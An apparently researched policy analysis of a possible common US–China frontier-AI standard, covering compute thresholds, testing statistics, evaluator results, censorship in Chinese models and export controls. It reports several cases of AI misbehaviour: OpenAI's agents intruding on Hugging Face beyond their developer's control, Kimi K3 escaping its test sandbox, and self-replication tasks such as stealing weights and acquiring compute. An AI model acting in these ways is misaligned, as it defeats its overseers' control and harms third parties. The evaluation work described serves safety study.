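The World Internet Conference's experts define frontier AI by what it can do and set no threshold for training compute. Their definition includes agents, groups of agents and robots built on the most capable models. California and the EU start with training compute, which officials can estimate before training begins.

Training compute is a poor guide to the capability of some Chinese models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model of December 2024 used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. By that rule, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek nevertheless claimed that V3 performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time. A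 standard based only on compute would have missed V3 at either threshold, and American negotiators would probably notice that such a standard favoured developers who get more from each chip.

A standard based only on ability would require officials to test every model to learn which ones need testing. Combining ability with compute would help. The standard could automatically require developers to test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and use a short set of common tests to identify smaller models that perform equally well.

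TC260's grading would need a bigger change. The third framework grades risk by setting, capability and scale of use, but only capability applies to a model in a locked laboratory.

*Illustrative clause: the standard covers any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, or that performs as well as such a model on agreed tests, including models that only the developer's staff use.*

### Counting bad answers and testing abilities

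Two governments with identical clauses could still get different results if they tested for them differently. GB/T 45654 requires at least 90 per cent acceptable answers from a sample of at least 1,000. This makes sense for offensive speech, because each insult does limited harm, the harm adds up, and a regulator wants to know roughly how often it happens, which a sample of 1,000 is large enough to show. A chatbot that answers acceptably 92 per cent of the time in general use would pass about 99 times in 100, while one that does so 88 per cent of the time would pass about 3 times in 100.

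With weapons, a single answer could do most of the harm. Suppose testers send a model 1,000 independent requests for help with a nerve agent, and it refuses every one. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.3 per cent, or roughly three divided by the number of tests. A model that passed every test could still fail about 3,000 times in a million similar requests. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need about three million requests without a failure.

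A determined person can keep asking. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 37 per cent chance of passing a test of 1,000 attempts with no failures. Someone who then makes another 1,000 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one dangerous answer.

These calculations favor the model by assuming that real requests resemble the test questions. Attackers look for requests that the testers did not think of, and share the ones that work. But some of the failures would be useless recipes, so the failure rate overstates the danger if testers count every answer that is not a refusal as a failure.

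A capability test like OpenAI's starts with a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If that version cannot help with the weapon, the refusal rate makes little difference. If it can help, the developer must either show that its safeguards would stop a determined attacker or withhold the model. Pass rates are useful at that later stage for comparing sets of safeguards.

One success in testing proves that a model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers gave up too soon. A good test therefore needs skilled people and plenty of time, and a regulator that registers hundreds of chatbots a year would struggle to provide both for each one.

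TC260's drafters accept the main reason for testing this way. They write in the third framework that people may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-source models, and that the developer cannot repair every copy. An official can therefore learn little about an altered version from a refusal rate measured on the original. China's filing test does not yet take this into account, but Zhang and colleagues think regulators could add dangerous-capability tests to it, since they already set numerical thresholds for content.

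### What evaluators have found

An early Chinese result and an American one were similar on biology. Shanghai AI Laboratory's first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, sorted models into green, yellow and red zones in July 2025 and placed none in the red zone for any danger. For biological and chemical risks, the evaluators could not rule out that most of the models were yellow. Two months earlier, Anthropic had been unable to rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached its own threshold for help with CBRN weapons, and had added protections as a precaution. The thresholds differed, but both groups concluded that their tests could no longer show the models to be safe.

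The Shanghai evaluators found less risk in other areas. No model reached yellow for hacking or for uncontrolled AI research. Most models were green for strategic deception and self-replication, although some reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, were yellow. Most models were yellow for persuasion. OpenAI has since classed two models as Critical for hacking, and the Chinese hacking grades from 2025 don't indicate what a Chinese evaluator would find in those two.

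The laboratory's February 2026 update covers hacking, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It uses more complex hacking scenarios, tests how well one language model can persuade another, and examines whether agents become less safe as they add to their own memory and tools. It leaves out biological and chemical weapons, although Chinese and American texts agree more on that danger than on any other.

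Concordia AI covers those weapons in a separate project. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* introduces a platform that tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Its first report covered the third quarter of 2025. Concordia AI argues that developers' own reports are not standardised or independently checked, and that one-off outside tests cannot show change over time. If a Chinese organisation runs the same tests on American and Chinese models every quarter, officials on both sides at least have figures they can compare.

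Chinese companies have published little else to compare. Another Concordia survey, cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that only 3 of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. American and British agencies have filled part of the gap by testing Chinese models themselves. The British AI Security Institute got an unplanned result in August 2026, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 bypassed the sandbox, or isolated environment, used to test it, The Straits Times reports. Chinese evaluators have also found weaknesses in domestic models. The state-affiliated think tank that ranked loss of control fairly low tested coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against misuse for hacking.

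Tests of self-replication show how far a result depends on the design of the test. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave agent tools to two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, and told them to copy themselves. The researchers announced that AI had crossed a red line after Llama produced a separate working copy in 50 per cent of trials and Qwen did so in 90 per cent.

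In April 2025, the British AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which divides self-replication into 20 groups of tasks, such as getting money and computing power, stealing a model's parameters from a protected server, and keeping the copy running. Given ten attempts at each task, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups, but in only 9 when the tasks were hardest. It had trouble passing companies' identity checks on new customers and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that current models were not yet a credible threat.

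Both results may well be correct. The Fudan team tested whether a model could start a second copy of itself, and the British team tested whether it could keep itself running in the world without help. If a common standard prohibited "self-replication" without specifying which of these it meant, a Chinese laboratory could fail a model that a British one would pass. The stricter reading here came from China, which is some evidence against the view that only Westerners take loss of control seriously.

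### The Hugging Face intrusion under three texts

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 gives the definitions a harder test.

This was not a safety failure under GB/T 45654, because the agents were not serving the public. Even if a public chatbot had done the same thing, no question in the test bank could have revealed it.

Two entries in TC260's third framework cover the event. The first is behaviour that departs from expectations, which the framework classes as a flaw in the model and illustrates with a very similar break-in. The second is autonomous cyber-attack, which it classes as a danger from use. One intrusion could therefore call for two sets of countermeasures, one for those who build models and one for those who deploy them. The second entry also describes an agent that comes up with the idea of attacking by itself, whereas OpenAI had asked for hacking and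 the agents chose only the target.

The agents' behaviour probably qualifies under SB 53, since they evaded their developer's control and attacked a company without meaningful human oversight, but the damage does not, because there are no reports of deaths or of losses near 1 billion dollars. The law defines a *risk*, though, so a developer that had seen its agents do this would have to ask whether more capable ones could do the same to a hospital or a power grid. The EU's code might require a faster response to the event itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, even if no one is hurt.

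Not all of the illustrative clauses pass this test. The severity clause excludes the intrusion, while the hacking clause covers it because Hugging Face gave no permission. It is unclear whether the control clause covers it, because that depends on whether the operator could "promptly stop" the agents, and an operator who has not noticed an intrusion may still be able to stop it. The wording should be "does not notice or cannot promptly stop it". A developer could then lose its licence over an intrusion in which nobody died, so a government that wanted to protect its leading company would have a reason to prefer the original wording.

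## What each party would give up

A government could accept every clause of a common standard and still object to its omissions. In the United States and Europe, one likely objection is that a licence would make developers look respectable even if their models censor political speech.

If a DeepSeek model passed common tests for weapons, hacking and loss of control, a hospital in Ohio or a ministry in Nairobi might take its licence as a general mark of quality and never ask how it handles politics. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* describes a debate in Washington over whether to ban Chinese models or restrict them. The licence would make a ban harder to defend, because the American government would have recognised a test that those models passed.

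### How much exported models censor

Many people outside China now use these models. NIST reported in September 2025 that downloads of DeepSeek's models had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested nine models, four of them Chinese, on 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions came from events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. Pan and Xu asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, ChatGLM refused 10 per cent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 per cent and BaiChuan 60 per cent. None of the five foreign models refused more than 2.8 per cent of the time.

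Some answers were badly wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so general weakness in the Chinese models is unlikely to explain it. But three of the four Chinese models dated from 2023, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved that regulation caused the refusals.

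A newer experiment by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested whether the country named in a request affects whether a model refuses it. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful politics, each in three versions that differed only in the cities and government named. In English, four Chinese models refused 86.1 per cent of the requests set in China, 24.0 per cent of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5 per cent of those set in an invented place. Moonshot's Kimi gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but in the Chinese version it sent the user to official channels.

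The Chinese models were more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to criticise the government. They refused 54 per cent of requests to mobilise people *in support of* the government, and 42 per cent of requests to criticise it without organising anyone. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models gave fewer outright refusals. But they dodged the request in 23 per cent of their political answers, compared with 2 per cent in English, which a test that counted only refusals would have missed.

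American models also refused 22.9 per cent of the requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. When Liu and colleagues compared political requests with other harmful ones, the Chinese models' extra refusals of political requests were not statistically significant. The evidence that Chinese models treat China as a special case is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they avoid politics in general.

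Most foreign businesses would rarely notice Chinese models refusing to answer. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), Chinese models refused to answer questions about finance in 18 of 23,736 attempts. Fifteen refusals came from three DeepSeek models, which each refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. An exile group planning a petition about Tibet would probably have a much worse experience.

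### Whether the censorship travels with the weights

A company can build censorship into a model's weights (its trained parameters) or add a filter on its own servers. Only the censorship in the weights remains when someone runs an open-weight model elsewhere.

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 censored its answers even when people ran it privately. They collected about 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored but three American models did not treat as harmful. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97 per cent of them and refused the rest. The researchers selected prompts that R1 censored, so the total does not show how often an ordinary user would encounter censorship.

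Censorship may also depend on who runs the model. In the financial test, Kimi K2.6 refused no questions when the researchers reached it through an intermediary, but they warn that Moonshot's own service might still have filtered the same questions. A licensing body that wanted to measure censorship would have to specify the operator as well as the model.

People who run the weights themselves can also remove much of the censorship. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), some groups retrained R1 on factual answers to questions it had suppressed, and others removed the parameters most closely linked to censorship. Both methods preserved most of the model's other abilities. The American company CTGT trained a smaller model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts. Albergotti reports that the smaller model did not pick up the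 censorship, though this was one company's test of one pair of models.

Developers in other countries also build on Chinese weights. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it launched in March 2026, is based on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion is based on Alibaba's Qwen. CTGT's result does not show what these models inherited, because their developers started from the weights, while CTGT used only the answers.

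China could make a similar complaint about American models. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared how favourably 19 models described 3,991 political figures. The models' positions differed by region, and American models also differed from one another on progressive values. A Chinese official could therefore say that a common licence would give legitimacy to American political views. But describing a politician favourably is much milder than refusing to help with a petition.

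### What the West would leave to national law

The common standard would also leave out privacy, discrimination and manipulation. The EU would keep its own broader requirements, so Europeans would lose little immediate protection. But the EU would lose a chance to spread its rules, and licensed companies might cite their licences when lobbying for lighter regulation in Europe.

Americans' legal protection would depend more on which state they live in. The United States relies heavily on its states for privacy law, and the White House opposes state regulation of AI. If a common standard left a harm to national law, people would be protected only if a national or state law covered it.

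### China's open models

China would give up any mention of content security in the common standard. This would change little at home, because the CAC could go on testing chatbots. Abroad, the standard would allow an American company to distribute a version of DeepSeek retrained to discuss Tiananmen Square. Officials who see a standard limited to catastrophic risks as a Western agenda would also find nothing in it about sovereignty or access to chips.

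China would probably give up more by accepting limits on dangerous abilities. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) argues that publishing weights has won Chinese developers trust and users around the world, though it has reduced their revenue. Publishing weights also suits a country short of advanced chips, because foreign users run the models on their own hardware.

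If a standard restricted models that can break into well-protected systems, Moonshot would have to keep such a model closed or weaken it before release, because it cannot cut off people who have downloaded the weights.

A limit set at OpenAI's Critical level might not affect Chinese open models yet. In CAISI's evaluation, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can write exploits for known flaws. That was higher than the previous best open-weight model, but OpenAI reports 100 per cent for Astra. The gap is large, though the two organisations may have run the test differently. The limit would start to constrain Chinese developers as they caught up, when it would also matter most to everyone else.

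Beijing has been considering its own limits on overseas access to China's top AI models. The Straits Times reported in July that officials had discussed them with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026). In a speech that month, Xi encouraged open source but called for "security and controllability". Webster concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the government has not decided how to balance the two.

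On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a model that met any one of three conditions:

- It took at least 10^26 operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a recognised measure.

ChinaTalk, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had met the first condition by 20 October, and that four had met the second. The threshold in the first condition is the same as California's, and the commerce ministry said it had consulted international practice. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) adds that the draft would ban the export of some tools that write malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure or defence systems.

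China's export controls overlap with a catastrophic-only standard but have a different purpose. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) presents them as a way to protect national security and keep core technology from leaving the country. They also cover technology for China's minority languages, and they do not restrict a dangerous model that stays in China.

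The draft is more lenient towards open models than its thresholds suggest. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal reports that the ministry has proposed automatic licences for open-source releases. Technology already public would be exempt, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which still described the controls as a proposal on 3 December. Since October, a temporary rule has required exports of the listed technologies to be registered. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply of open models but is not doing so.

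Chinese companies have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their new models. China would therefore give up less under a common standard than it would have a year earlier. But Beijing can now relax its own controls to win customers in India or tighten them for leverage in trade talks, and it would lose some of that freedom under a standard shared with Washington.

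### Secret abilities and military systems

An evaluator who tests how well a model can hack may learn about every flaw the model finds. Suppose an American team tests a Chinese model, and the model finds a previously unknown flaw in a common router. The team could warn the manufacturer or tell an intelligence agency that would rather use the flaw.

China would have some reason to distrust CAISI, whose listed duties include working with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on evaluations. CAISI must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and help ensure American dominance of international standards. With those duties, it would find it difficult to run a scheme that gave China a say over what American companies may release.

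China's new registration duty could also hinder foreign testing. It applies to licensing listed technology for use abroad, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal give model weights as an example. A Chinese company might have to register the transfer before sending a closed model's weights to a foreign testing laboratory. Testing each model in its own country would avoid this.

Military systems would probably be exempt from the standard, as they are from existing laws, and the presidents' reported agreement on military decisions would not change that. The exemption could also let a company use a defence contract to train a model that its licence would forbid, then sell the public a weaker version. Drafters could prevent this by exempting only systems that the armed forces build and run themselves, which would keep the company's laboratory under the standard.

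### Countries outside the rivalry

Many governments care more about access to good AI and its effect on jobs than about losing control of it. About 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed a statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 whose priorities included digital divides and the future of work. The United States and Britain declined to sign. Xi warned in July 2026 that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran (2026).

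The agenda Bessent outlined in September was much narrower. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he mentioned uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons abilities to non-state actors. This list doesn't address the problems of a clerk in Manila whose employer replaces her with an agent, or a Kenyan farmer whose loan application a model rejects because it was trained on foreign borrowers. Both would still benefit from anything that prevented a pandemic.

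China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, which would give poorer countries a better chance to raise such subjects. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". China has another venue, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July.

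Limits on open-weight models would also hurt third countries, which would have had no part in negotiating them. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the risk for Indian businesses that use DeepSeek and Qwen. The Chinese draft would not restrict access through apps and online services. But a business that uses an online service must send its data to the supplier, who can raise the price or end access. With downloaded weights, the business can keep running the model on its own computers.

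The Daily Jagran reports that India's government prefers flexible rules suited to local needs over strict, uniform ones. India may still accept a narrow standard, because it would leave the country free to decide most questions for itself.

### A common core with national rules on top

The usual remedy for these losses combines a common core with separate national rules. A developer takes the catastrophic-risk test once, in its home country, and other members accept the result. Each country then applies its own rules on speech, privacy or discrimination before letting the product into its market.

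Suppose a French company passes the core test and wants to offer a chatbot in China. The CAC asks the chatbot 300 questions that it must refuse under GB/T 45654. The chatbot answers 60 of them, mostly about Taiwan and the Communist Party. The limit is 15, so the CAC turns the company down. The company can build a more restricted version for China or stay out, and its core licence remains valid everywhere else.

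The core licence would be of little use to the company in China, where, according to Pan and Xu, the authorities have blocked ChatGPT since February 2023. It would be more useful in countries that would otherwise each repeat the weapons tests.

The refusal is a trade barrier in the ordinary sense, because it keeps a foreign product out. Whether it is unfair depends partly on how China treats its own companies. If a Chinese chatbot also answered 60 of the questions and the CAC registered it anyway, the French company would have a good complaint. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on services let a country restrict trade where necessary to protect public morals or public order, but do not allow arbitrary discrimination or disguised protection for local companies.

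China lost a similar case in 2009. It had allowed only certain state-owned companies to import foreign books, films and recordings, and argued that it needed them to screen the content. The United States did not challenge China's right to censor. The WTO's Appellate Body found that the government could review the content itself, so the limit on importers was not necessary. By the same reasoning, China could probably require a foreign chatbot to pass its content test, but would find it harder to justify a ban on all foreign chatbots. A challenge to such a ban would work only where China had promised to open that market. The Appellate Body has also been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, when American vetoes of new appointments left it with too few members.

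A pretext is harder to prove. If the CAC rejected the French chatbot a week after France restricted Chinese electric cars, and would not say which answers had failed, people would suspect retaliation. Washington could reject a licensed Chinese model over its answers about Taiwan when its real aim was to protect American suppliers. The standard could require any country that rejects a model to state in writing which rule the developer broke, and forbid it from recording a content failure as a failure of the core test.

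### Silence and endorsement

Supporters of a narrow standard reply that leaving a subject out does not mean approving of what developers do about it. A pilot's licence, for example, shows that someone can fly but is not an endorsement of their politics. MeriTalk reports that CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation included a similar warning that including a model "does not imply recommendation or endorsement".

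The same episode shows the limits of such warnings. CAISI also cautioned that its measurements had known methodological limitations, but the commerce secretary said the report clearly showed that "American AI dominates". Developers would be no more careful when advertising a licence. It would help to give the licence a narrower name, such as "certificate of catastrophic-risk testing", and to ban developers from advertising it as general approval.

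The objection that officials have limited time is harder to answer. CAISI has 10 million dollars a year and would have little left for other work if it had to test every frontier model for weapons and hacking risks. In a large government, though, privacy lawyers and biologists usually work for different agencies, so they would compete mainly for the attention of ministers and legislators. A small country might have five officials for all its AI policy, and if they spent a year putting a weapons test into law, nobody would be working on biased hiring software.

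### Which losses better drafting could prevent

However the standard is worded, its narrow scope means the parties would have to leave out content security, chips, privacy and jobs. Governments could cover jobs and access to AI in a second agreement signed at the same time. This might win over poorer countries, but the United States might reject the second agreement.

The burden on open-weight developers also comes mostly from the standard's scope. A standard meant to prevent catastrophe has to deal with copies of a model that nobody can recall, and drafters can only choose how dangerous a model must be before a limit applies.

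Drafting has more influence over whether buyers mistake a licence for general approval, whether a company can use a defence contract to avoid the rules, and whether a regulator can refuse a licence for political reasons and call it a safety failure. Drafting can also limit what foreign evaluators see, but each government would then have to rely more on its rival's word.
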